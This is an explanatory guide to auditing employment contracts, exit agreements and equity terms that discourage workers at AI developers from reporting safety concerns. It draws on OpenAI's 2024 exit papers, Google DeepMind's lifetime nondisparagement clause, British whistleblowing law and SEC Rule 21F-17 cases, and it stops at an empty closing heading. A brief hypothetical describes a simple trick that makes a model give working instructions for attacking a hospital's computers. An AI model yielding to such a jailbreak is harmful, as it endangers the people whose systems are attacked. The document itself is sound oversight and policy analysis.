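# Reviewing employment agreements for clauses that deter employees from reporting safety concerns

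## How an employment agreement can keep a safety concern from being reported

Companies that develop artificial intelligence ask their workers to promise secrecy because a competitor would gain a great deal from a leading model's trained weights or the methods behind it. The same promises can stop a worker from warning anyone about a danger. A reviewer of employment agreements, who may be an outside auditor, a board committee or a lawyer, looks for terms that have this effect. The reviewer reads all the *employment documents*, meaning everything a worker signs or has to obey, from the offer letter to the exit paperwork.

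Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped to create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks. Some developers have set up reporting channels for these people, such as a hotline, a web form or a named official. Whether employees dare to use them depends partly on documents written for other purposes, including employment agreements.

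### From the offer letter to the last day

A hypothetical developer has 4,000 current employees. Another 600 people left in the past five years, and it has signed 25 settlement agreements with workers. In this example, Ruth joins as a safety engineer to test whether new models would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Ruth's offer letter sets her pay and makes her employment *at will*, the usual American arrangement, under which either side may end it at any time without giving a reason. A sentence near the end makes the offer conditional on her signing the company's other agreements, so she signs a confidentiality agreement the same afternoon. Its core is a *confidentiality clause*, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, in which she promises not to disclose the employer's information. It covers all nonpublic information about the company's technology, plans and business, including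 every test result she will produce, and the promise has no end date.

An employment agreement can deter reporting through fear of a lawsuit. Bullock and Arnold think that a company might well lose if it sued a genuine whistleblower over an NDA, but that the threat could still keep people quiet. Being fired costs an employee her salary, but being sued can leave her with legal bills larger than her savings, even if she wins. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 and then criticized the company in public, had always been prepared to be fired. She said the risk of "being sued by Google is different" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

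Some employment agreements include a *nondisparagement clause*, a promise not to criticize the employer, even truthfully and without revealing secrets. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many workers at DeepMind's London lab signed one as a condition of employment. One of them told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people".

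Ruth receives the handbook as a link, and the company can revise it without asking her to sign again. Its main effect is to leave her unsure what she may report. One page encourages everyone to raise safety concerns, while another forbids sharing sensitive information without authorization and defines neither "sensitive" nor "authorization". In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, it said, had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI answered, without giving details, that the firings "were not about safety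 concerns or speaking out". A colleague who stayed has no way to tell which account is right, and knows only that the company fired three people under an information rule and that at least one of them believed he had followed it.

Ruth also receives an equity grant, made up of shares that *vest*, meaning they become hers in stages as she works. *Vested equity* is the part she has already earned. Because the company is private, she cannot sell her shares on a stock exchange. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees in this position often depend on *tender offers*, organized sales that the company controls, to turn their shares into money. The plan rules may also contain a *clawback*, which lets the company cancel or take back vested equity, or a *repurchase right*, which lets it buy back a holder's shares,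 sometimes against the holder's will.

None of these terms mentions safety or speech. But suppose Ruth's vested shares are worth $1.5 million on paper, and she thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the company would use such a term against a critic. Her expected loss from speaking is $75,000, and reporting earns her nothing. That figure probably understates the deterrent, because she fears losing most of her savings at once. She could make this calculation even if the company had never used the term against anyone.

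The joining papers also include an *arbitration agreement*, under which Ruth and the company take their disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are private, so she cannot look up how the company treated the last engineer who complained. A company can also use arbitration to silence someone directly. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of public policy, published a book criticizing the company, and its owner Meta then enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on a London stage months later, miming sealed lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook.

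In her third year, Ruth finds that a simple trick defeats the safeguards on a new model. She tells her manager, who thanks her, but the launch goes ahead. She resigns, and the company sends her a *separation agreement*, a contract that offers money in return for promises. Ruth would receive four months' pay. In return, she would sign a *general release*, which waives her legal claims against the employer, and promise never to disparage the company or reveal the agreement's terms or existence. The promise to keep the agreement secret is easy to overlook, but it would prevent her from asking former colleagues whether they had signed the same thing, or telling anyone why she was staying silent. (OpenAI's exit papers, which became public in May 2024, also put vested equity at stake.) If Ruth refuses to sign, she gives up the four months' pay and is still bound by the confidentiality agreement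 she signed on her first afternoon.

If the company had fired her and she had claimed retaliation, the two sides might have reached a *settlement*, in which she drops the claim in exchange for money and both keep the matter secret. Some of the invented developer's 25 settlements may involve people who raised a problem and suffered for it. The 4,000 current staff would learn more from those files about whether reporting is safe than from any policy, but the secrecy terms prevent them from seeing the files.

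### Three audiences for a concern

Ruth could report her finding about the safeguards to people inside the company (her manager, a safety committee or the board), to a public authority (such as a regulator or a state attorney general), or to the press and the public. A clause can block one of these routes and leave another open, so a reviewer should check each route separately. The wordings below are invented, and the entries describe their literal effect, before any law that might override them.

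| Invented wording | People inside | Public authorities | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information outside the Company." | Open | Closed | Closed |
| The same, "except to a government agency" | Open | Open | Closed |
| "Employee shall not disparage the Company to any person." | Closed to criticism | Closed to criticism | Closed to criticism, even from public facts |
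| "Employee shall notify the Legal Department before contacting any agency." | Open | Open only to someone who first reveals herself to the company | Unaffected |
| "The Company may repurchase vested shares at its discretion." | Open, with money at risk | Open, with money at risk | Open, with money at risk |

The exception in the second row is a *carve-out*, wording that exempts certain disclosures from a restriction.

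The law can make a report a *protected disclosure*, one that an employer may not punish or may not forbid by contract. This protection depends heavily on who receives the report. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. That section covers only reports, made to the government or inside the company, that somebody has broken a law or regulation, so it may not cover a report of weak safeguards on a new model. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, extends protection somewhat further for catastrophic risks.

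The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even if no one had broken a law. It would also make contractual waivers of those rights unenforceable. As of August 2026 it was still a proposal, with nearly identical text proposed as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The bill covers reports to the employer or the government, but Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. Outside evaluators such as METR are neither staff nor government, so unless a contract names them as permitted recipients, a cautious employee has to assume that disclosures to them are unprotected too.

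Sources differ on how far to protect the third route, public disclosure. Bullock and Arnold accept that a whistleblower law with too wide a scope might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, is more permissive. Its criteria for whistleblowing policies include protection for responsible disclosure to the media when internal and regulatory channels have failed, or when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. This disagreement is only about confidential information. The trade-secret argument supports a clause that stops employees from giving model weights to newspapers, but not a nondisparagement clause that stops Ruth from criticizing a launch on the basis of test results the company has already published.

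The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed known cases and found that in most of them people raised the concern internally first, and that outside reporting usually came after internal reporting had failed. Its collection has 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones. These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate how many people gave up after the first attempt. Still, they suggest that a contract that blocks outside reporting does most of its harm after internal reporting has failed, when the worker has the most reason to go elsewhere.

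### Why a reviewer of reporting channels has to read contracts

Suppose the invented developer's safety hotline received two reports last year. The number of reports is roughly the number of staff, times the share who have a concern, times the chance that a person with a concern reports it. If 1 percent of the 4,000 staff had a concern and one in twenty of those people reported it, the hotline would receive 40 × 0.05 = 2 reports, and 38 people would have kept their concerns to themselves. The hotline would also receive two reports if only two people had a concern and both reported it. A count of zero is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody had a concern or that everyone who had one was too afraid to report it.

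Employment documents affect the last factor in that product, the willingness to report. A bad manager can also frighten employees without putting anything in writing. But a reviewer can get the documents without asking frightened employees to identify themselves, and the documents sometimes contradict the company's published policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Meta reasonable scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but calls that policy "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

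Employees probably don't reread their contracts on an ordinary day, but an engineer who is thinking about calling a regulator has an obvious reason to check what she signed. She may interpret the wording differently from a judge. According to Sayidali and colleagues' summary, a March 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that sweeping NDAs deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that they are unenforceable. The finding does not measure how many reports a given clause suppresses, but it implies that reviewers need to consider more than whether a clause would survive in court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already applies this principle in finance, where its Rule 21F-17 makes imposing a silencing agreement a violation in itself.

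### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, a few weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit papers, current and former employees of frontier AI companies made the complaint themselves in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Of the 13 signatories, 11 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the six who signed anonymously included all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text.

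The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account. Broad confidentiality agreements, they wrote, blocked them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", which are the first of the three audiences. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

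They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not enter into or enforce any agreement that prohibits criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
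4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it means tolerating the release of real secrets. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but said that employees should remain free to go to the public until then. They did not define "risk-related", so a company and a critic could easily disagree about whether a particular complaint qualifies.

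The words "enter into or enforce" in the first principle are the important ones for someone reviewing a contract. If a company only promises not to enforce a clause, the clause stays in the signed document, where the next worried engineer will find it. Anthropic publicly renounced nondisparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Google took the weaker course, according to Breese, who reported in November 2026 that an executive had told UK staff the company would not enforce its lifetime clause against people who criticized it after leaving. Two people from DeepMind had signed the letter more than two years earlier.

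## Lifetime bans on criticism at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose people signed the letter, have both asked workers to promise never to criticize them, even after leaving. OpenAI put the promise in its exit papers, and departing employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Google put it in the contracts that some London staff signed when they joined. Former employees and reporters revealed both clauses, but a reviewer with access to the exit papers and contracts could have found them much earlier.

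### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 several prominent people left OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than existing ones. Few former employees would talk about the company, and on May 17 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper explained why. OpenAI's exit agreement, which she had seen, banned departing staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage of her report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

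OpenAI's staff held share-like units instead of ordinary shares, and the terms that put those units at risk lay in four places.

| Document | What it contained | What someone reading it alone might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | A line under which a leaver who refused to sign a general release gave up even vested units | The company wants departing staff to waive legal claims, as many employers do |
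| Separation letter | A 60-day limit for signing the release and keeping the units | An administrative deadline |
| Exit agreement | A lifelong nondisparagement clause and a promise to keep the agreement itself secret | A harsh contract that a leaver could turn down |
| Incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity | Broad power to claw back former employees' equity or block them from selling it | Company-law terms that have nothing to do with speech |

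An engineer who read her OpenAI employment contract carefully on joining would have learned that she would one day have to sign a release, but not that the release would also stop her from criticizing the company. The separation letter told departing employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, and it did not mention criticism either. The exit agreement came closest to revealing the whole threat, because it offered employees only equity they had already earned in return for their promises. But to judge whether OpenAI could take that equity away, the engineer would have had to read the holding company's documents.

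The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. An employee who relied on the letter could therefore find that she no longer had anything to sign. Seven days is also little time to find an employment lawyer and have them read a long, complicated agreement.

A court would probably not have upheld all of this. A contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, an online discussion, thought the agreement "completely unenforceable", but was arguing from general principles of contract law and had not seen the contracts. The employment contract had warned only of a general release, and an employee who accepts that condition has not accepted a lifelong ban on criticism. Contract law also generally requires a company to give something new in return for a new promise, and OpenAI was offering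 people what they already had. OpenAI could have replied that the units had carried the release condition from the start, so keeping them was a real benefit. That might justify a release alone, but it is a much weaker argument for a nondisparagement clause that the earlier documents never mentioned. Even so, a departing employee who wanted to rely on the arguments against the agreement had to risk her equity.

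Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name, made that bet when he refused to sign OpenAI's papers on leaving in April 2024. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. Ruth, in the earlier example, put her chance of losing her shares at one in twenty. OpenAI's papers, read literally, made Kokotajlo's loss certain, so staying free to criticize the company would cost him the full $1.7 million.

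Because he had not signed, he could also discuss the exit agreement openly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that he was one of the group of insiders who that June accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns. Few people can afford to refuse to sign. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so it had been in place for about five years before the public heard of it.

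### What Altman said he knew

On May 18, 2024, the day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologized for the provision and said he "did not know this was happening and I should have". The company said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. It soon sent former staff a memo, which *OpenAI fallout* quotes, promising that it would never take vested equity.

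Four days later, Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The signatures on them made the apology harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on April 10, 2023.

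Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows only that he had the chance to read a passage giving the company wide power over former employees' equity. It doesn't show that he knew how the exit papers were using that power, and chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers prepare. Kwon is harder to excuse. He told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier, and that "the fact that it went this long before the catch is on me". But the condition in the letter is a single plain sentence, so either he knew about it when he signed, or he signed a letter about people's life savings without taking in what it said.

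The signatures show a reviewer whom to interview. The reviewer doesn't need to determine what Altman knew.

To find OpenAI's clause, a reviewer would have had to ask for the documents given to departing employees as well as new ones. The reviewer would also have needed the holding company's documents, which belong to a separate legal entity and which a request for "employment agreements" could easily miss. A search of these documents for "disparage" would have found the exit agreement without the equity terms behind it, while a search for "vested" could have found the equity terms without the ban on criticism. The reviewer would have had to read the documents together to work out what happened to a departing employee's equity units if she refused to sign the exit agreement, or if she signed it and criticized the company a year later. In both cases, OpenAI could take the units.

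### Google DeepMind's employment contracts

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through electricity grids more efficiently. She came to object to Google's military business, including Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. (Google says this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.) She also objected to an April 2026 contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

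Liguori first objected inside the company. Breese reports that she wrote to her team in August 2025 asking to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels, where, she said, posts containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon contract, without success.

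Liguori resigned on October 20, 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already doing, with researchers who had quit other jobs because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity. Her contract's ban on criticizing the company would have covered complaints about weak safeguards as well as military sales.

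She told the BBC that she was in principle forbidden to criticize Google for her entire life, and that she had decided to disregard the restriction. Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of people took part in an internal discussion organized by staff, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

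The Washington Post first reported the dispute on November 3. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. This evidence is enough to show that the clause exists, but not how many people have it in their contracts, and Google has not disclosed the number.

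Google made two concessions. The executive gave an assurance that it would not enforce the clause against departing employees, and a spokesperson said it had changed its contracts for new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as also telling the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." The company pointed to its internal channels for reporting concerns.

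Accounts differ on how much of the agreement Google removed from new contracts. The A.V. Club reports that Google removed all of it. Radar Digital reports that Google removed only the section that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, and the subheading of International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) likewise mentions only post-employment restrictions. If the narrower version is right, a new engineer may still have to promise not to criticize Google while she works there, when she is most likely to find something worth reporting. A reviewer would have to compare the old and new templates to find out.

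Existing contracts remain unchanged, and the employees who want Google to amend them have good reasons to ask for more than the executive's assurance, which Breese (2026) presents as a U-turn in *'Nice face of the devil'*. The assurance covers people who criticize the company after leaving, not current employees who want to speak. It is also less secure than an amendment. Under the doctrine of *promissory estoppel*, English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract term if someone has relied on it, but the company can often withdraw the promise by giving reasonable notice. Someone who criticized Google while the promise was in force would have a strong defense, but anyone deciding whether to speak in 2031 would first have to find out whether it still applied.

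On November 9, Ette Media credited Liguori with "inspiring other employees to fight gag clause" in the headline of its interview with her, *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). The dispute had apparently continued despite the assurance.

Google's clause was much easier to find than OpenAI's threat, because it was in a document that each affected employee had signed and could reread. Even so, many of them seem not to have noticed it, or to have forgotten it, until colleagues resigned. A reviewer would have needed the UK contract rather than the American template, including older versions. If the invented developer dropped a lifetime clause from its template tomorrow, a reviewer who asked for "the current employment contract" would receive a contract without the clause, while up to 4,000 current staff and 600 leavers remained under the old one.

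### What British law does to such a clause

Part of Google's clause may have no legal effect. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, makes a term of an agreement between a worker and an employer "void in so far as it purports to preclude" the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section covers employment contracts, settlements and exit agreements, and it applies to former employees because the Act's definition of a worker includes someone whose employment has ended.

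To make a protected disclosure under the Act, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. A danger to health or safety counts even if no law has been broken, so the British list is wider in this respect than the California section on reports of lawbreaking described earlier.

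The Act's protection also depends on who receives the report. The conditions are fairly easy to meet when a worker reports to her employer. If she reports to a *prescribed person*, meaning a regulator or other body on an official list, the matter must fall within that body's field, and she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. If she goes to a newspaper, she must normally meet further conditions. She must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also have already raised substantially the same information with her employer or a prescribed person, unless she reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for doing so or, where no prescribed person covers the subject, would probably destroy or conceal the evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

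Suppose Ruth works in London under a lifetime nondisparagement clause, and she tells her manager that a simple trick makes the new model give working instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. Because she has disclosed specific information about a danger to people's safety, section 43J would very probably prevent the company from using the clause against her. If the manager did nothing and she took the same facts to a newspaper, she would still have a good argument that the section protects her, but she would have to show that going to the press was reasonable. If she instead wrote online that the company "doesn't care about safety", the section would probably not help her. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure needs enough factual content and specificity to be capable of showing one of the listed wrongs, which a general opinion about a company's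 priorities usually lacks.

Much of what AI researchers want to say in public is opinion of this kind. They may think that a company is moving too fast, that its safety plan rests on weak assumptions, or that it should not sell to armies. Liguori wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions "will definitely be a net evil". It would be difficult to show that the Act covers that statement. But she might argue that some of her more specific statements about military uses show a danger to people's safety, and the Act does not require the danger to be in Britain.

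Because of the words "in so far as", section 43J also voids only the part of a clause that would block a protected disclosure and leaves the rest in force. The void part stays in the printed contract. Unlike the SEC's rule, section 43J sets no penalty for writing a clause that goes too far. A British employer therefore risks little under this section by using broad wording and leaving employees to work out which parts are void. A reviewer should look for a carve-out that mentions protected disclosures in plain language. Without one, the clause is no more enforceable, but it is more likely to deter someone.

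### Losing equity or facing a lawsuit

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, while Google asked new hires. Unlike a departing employee, a new hire doesn't know what she would be giving up the right to say. When Liguori joined DeepMind, she knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, and the Pentagon contract was almost three years away. New hires also have little reason to dwell on a clause about criticizing a company they are pleased to join, and Liguori told Biddle that DeepMind had been "a dream company".

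The difference in how each company could enforce the promise probably matters more. OpenAI's papers let it punish a critic without going to court. It could cancel her units or not let her sell them, and she would have had to sue to get them back. Google would have had to sue Liguori, prove that she broke the contract, and answer any defense under section 43J, all in public and against an engineer who had resigned on a point of conscience. The lawsuit would have drawn far more attention to her criticism than she could have drawn alone.

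That makes Google's threat less credible than OpenAI's, but it also makes the possible loss harder for an employee to estimate. Kokotajlo could put a figure on what he was risking, whereas someone Google sues faces a loss with no fixed limit, because in England the losing side usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs as well as its own.

Neither company is known to have enforced its ban. In their defense, OpenAI said that it had never taken back vested equity, and Google says that it does not enforce the clause against people who have left. If true, these statements are reassuring about how the companies treat people who speak, but they are not evidence that the clauses did little harm, because a clause that frightens everyone into silence never has to be enforced. A reviewer who finds no record of enforcement still needs to ask how many people bound by the clause have publicly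 criticized the company. Before May 2024, hardly any former OpenAI employees did so.

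## SEC Rule 21F-17 and the agreements it has been enforced against

Under Rule 21F-17, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, can fine a company for the wording of a clause itself. A British employer whose clause goes too far mostly risks being unable to enforce the excessive part. The SEC's published cases quote the clauses it objected to, so a reviewer can compare them with a developer's own documents line by line.

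### What the rule prohibits

Congress set up the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and Rule 21F-17 took effect in August 2011. The rule prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, except for some agreements that protect a lawyer's confidential dealings with a client.

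The SEC treats getting someone to sign a clause that impedes reporting to it as an action in itself, even if the company never enforces the clause or threatens to. It relies on the rule's words "any action", which are broader than enforcement or threats.

The SEC also reads "impede" broadly because its program works partly by paying whistleblowers. Perry and Riely (2024), in *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, put the award at 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects in a case that a whistleblower's information made possible. Ruth, the invented safety engineer, expected to lose $75,000 by speaking and to gain nothing. If she instead reported her employer for misleading investors and the SEC collected $20 million, her award would be at least $2 million. Even a one in twenty-five chance of that would be worth $80,000, slightly more than her expected loss. If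 she had signed an *award waiver*, a promise to give up any such money, she would still be free to report but would lose that $80,000 in expected value.

### Why the rule reaches private companies

The rule applies to any "person", which in American law includes companies, whether or not they are publicly traded. In September 2023 the SEC announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, for separation agreements that required employees to waive whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). Jason Burt, who directed the SEC's Denver office, said that "both private and public companies" had to understand the rule.

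Monolith had 236 employees, and only 22 departing employees had signed the agreement. *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* reports that Monolith was the first private company, other than brokers and investment advisers, that the SEC charged under the rule. Its author, Calitri, who works for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, points out that the SEC's jurisdiction also covers private companies' securities. An AI developer that sells shares to a few large investors can defraud them just as a listed company can.

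The limits of "no person" are less clear. After the SEC used the rule against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers for impeding their clients, a National Law Review article questioned whether the agency's jurisdiction extends to every person. That doubt matters little for a developer with outside investors and employees who hold its shares.

### The main cases

The companies below all settled, and none admitted the SEC's findings.

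| Company and date | Document | Offending words or terms | Penalty | Did the SEC identify anyone silenced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, April 2015 | Statement for witnesses in internal investigations | No discussion "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" | $130,000 | No |
| Monolith Resources, September 2023 | Separation agreement | A right to take part in an agency's case, "but not the right to recover money damages" | $225,000 | No |
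| CBRE, September 2023 | Release that leavers signed to receive separation pay | Employee "has not filed any complaint or charges against CBRE" | $375,000 | No |
| Seven companies, September 2024 | Employment, separation, retention, settlement and consulting agreements | In six of the seven, "disclaim and waive any right to share or participate in any monetary award" | $19,500 to $1,386,000 each, about $3 million in all | No |
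| Two Sigma, January 2025 | Separation agreement | A statement that the employee had filed no complaint with any government agency | $90 million, mainly for failures over its investment models | No |
| Foot Locker, May 2026 | Separation agreement | "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" | $148,000 | No |

The seven companies were Acadia Healthcare, a.k.a. Brands, AppFolio, IDEX, LSB Industries, Smart for Life and TransUnion.

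KBR's document is the easiest to miss. When someone alleged misconduct at KBR, an engineering company, its investigators had employees sign a secrecy statement at the start of their interviews. Company policy did not require the form, which KBR kept as an enclosure to an investigations manual, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015). A reviewer who asked for contracts and policies would probably never see such a form. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a secrecy statement that engineers sign when the company investigates a safety incident, which is when they know the most about it.

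### Foot Locker, step by step

Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements in return for severance pay. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the signers included senior executives, directors, and employees in finance and legal roles, who are more likely than most to come across a securities violation.

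The company's templates for layoffs, group reductions and individual departures differed in other ways, but all contained the same passage. Its first sentence stated that the agreement did not stop the employee from filing a charge with a government agency, including the SEC. In the next sentence, which began with "However", she gave up any award that might result. Someone skimming for a carve-out might well have stopped at the first sentence and missed the waiver.

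The SEC found that the passage created an impediment to reporting, because Foot Locker was paying people severance to give up a possible whistleblower award. It found a violation even though it knew of nobody who had stayed silent as a result and of no attempt to enforce the waiver.

Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it. But it failed to update all its forms, and some departing employees were still signing the old wording until June. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes the language as phased out and then removed before any contact, but the SEC confirmed only that the phasing out had begun by then. This kind of mistake is likely at companies with many templates, since whoever corrects the main form may not know that the others exist.

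Foot Locker's penalty came to $1,000 per agreement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The September 2024 penalties were much higher per agreement. Dividing them by the agreement counts in BCLP's *SEC Again Cracks Down on Companies that Restrict Whistleblowers* (2024) gives exactly $9,750 per agreement for five of the seven companies. Acadia, which had corrected some of its templates before hearing from the SEC, paid $9,000 per agreement, and IDEX paid $25,000 for each of its three agreements.

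Foot Locker's head start may explain some of its discount, but Acadia's head start was worth only $750 an agreement. The SEC's leadership had also changed. Debevoise notes that Foot Locker's settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Chairman Paul Atkins. One case is not enough to tell whether the lower rate is a policy.

If all 600 people who left the invented developer had signed an award waiver, the developer would owe $600,000 at Foot Locker's rate and $5.85 million at the usual 2024 rate. Neither is a large sum for a company with 4,000 staff. The company might worry more about the published order, which would quote its clause in full.

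### Recurring faults

Waivers of whistleblower awards are the most common fault in these cases. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* notes that all seven companies in the September 2024 group used them, although their agreements also stated that people could file a charge.

Some companies required employees to ask permission or give notice. KBR's witnesses needed the law department's approval. The securities firm Guggenheim put a similar requirement in its compliance manual, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had three consulting agreements that required a contractor to give at least ten days' written notice before making even a legally required disclosure. In practice, a duty to give notice may frighten people as much as a duty to ask permission, because the company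 learns who is talking to the regulator. TransUnion would also have had ten days to act on that information.

A third group of agreements required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint. The SEC (2023) found that CBRE, a property services company, made this statement a condition of separation pay from 2011 to 2022. An employee who had already written to the SEC could sign a false statement, refuse and lose the money, or explain to the company why she could not sign. Acadia went further in 56 separation and settlement agreements, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024). Departing employees promised, in broadly these terms, that they had not filed and would not file any complaint about past events, and that if an agency took up a complaint anyway, they would ask it to drop the matter.

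Many of these agreements had a carve-out that failed because of language elsewhere in the document. In 2015, CBRE added a paragraph stating that nothing in the agreement prohibited an employee from filing a charge with the SEC. But the paragraph covered only future reports, so an employee could still have to declare that she had not already filed a complaint. JD Supra quotes the SEC's conclusion that the carve-out "did not remedy the impeding effect".

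TransUnion's consulting agreements exempted only information that the law required a contractor to disclose, such as an answer to a court order or an agency's demand for data. No law requires most whistleblowers to come forward, so the exemption would not cover most tips to the SEC.

Davis Polk also warns that the in-house lawyers who review consulting agreements are often not the ones who handle employment agreements, and may not know about the rule. An AI developer that hires contractors to attack its models before release would have to check their agreements too.

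*SEC Charges Seven Public Companies with Violations of Whistleblower Protection Rule* (Securities Lawyer 101, 2024) reports that a search of five years of the SEC's public filings found the waiver sentence used by six of the seven companies at more than a dozen others. The search did not establish whether those companies had since changed their forms. Private developers rarely have to publish their employment contracts, so an outsider cannot run the same search on them, but a reviewer with the files can do it in minutes. Useful search phrases include "monetary award", "has not filed", "prior written notice" and "required by law". A search for "whistleblower" would have missed most of the clauses quoted here.

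### The objection that nobody was harmed

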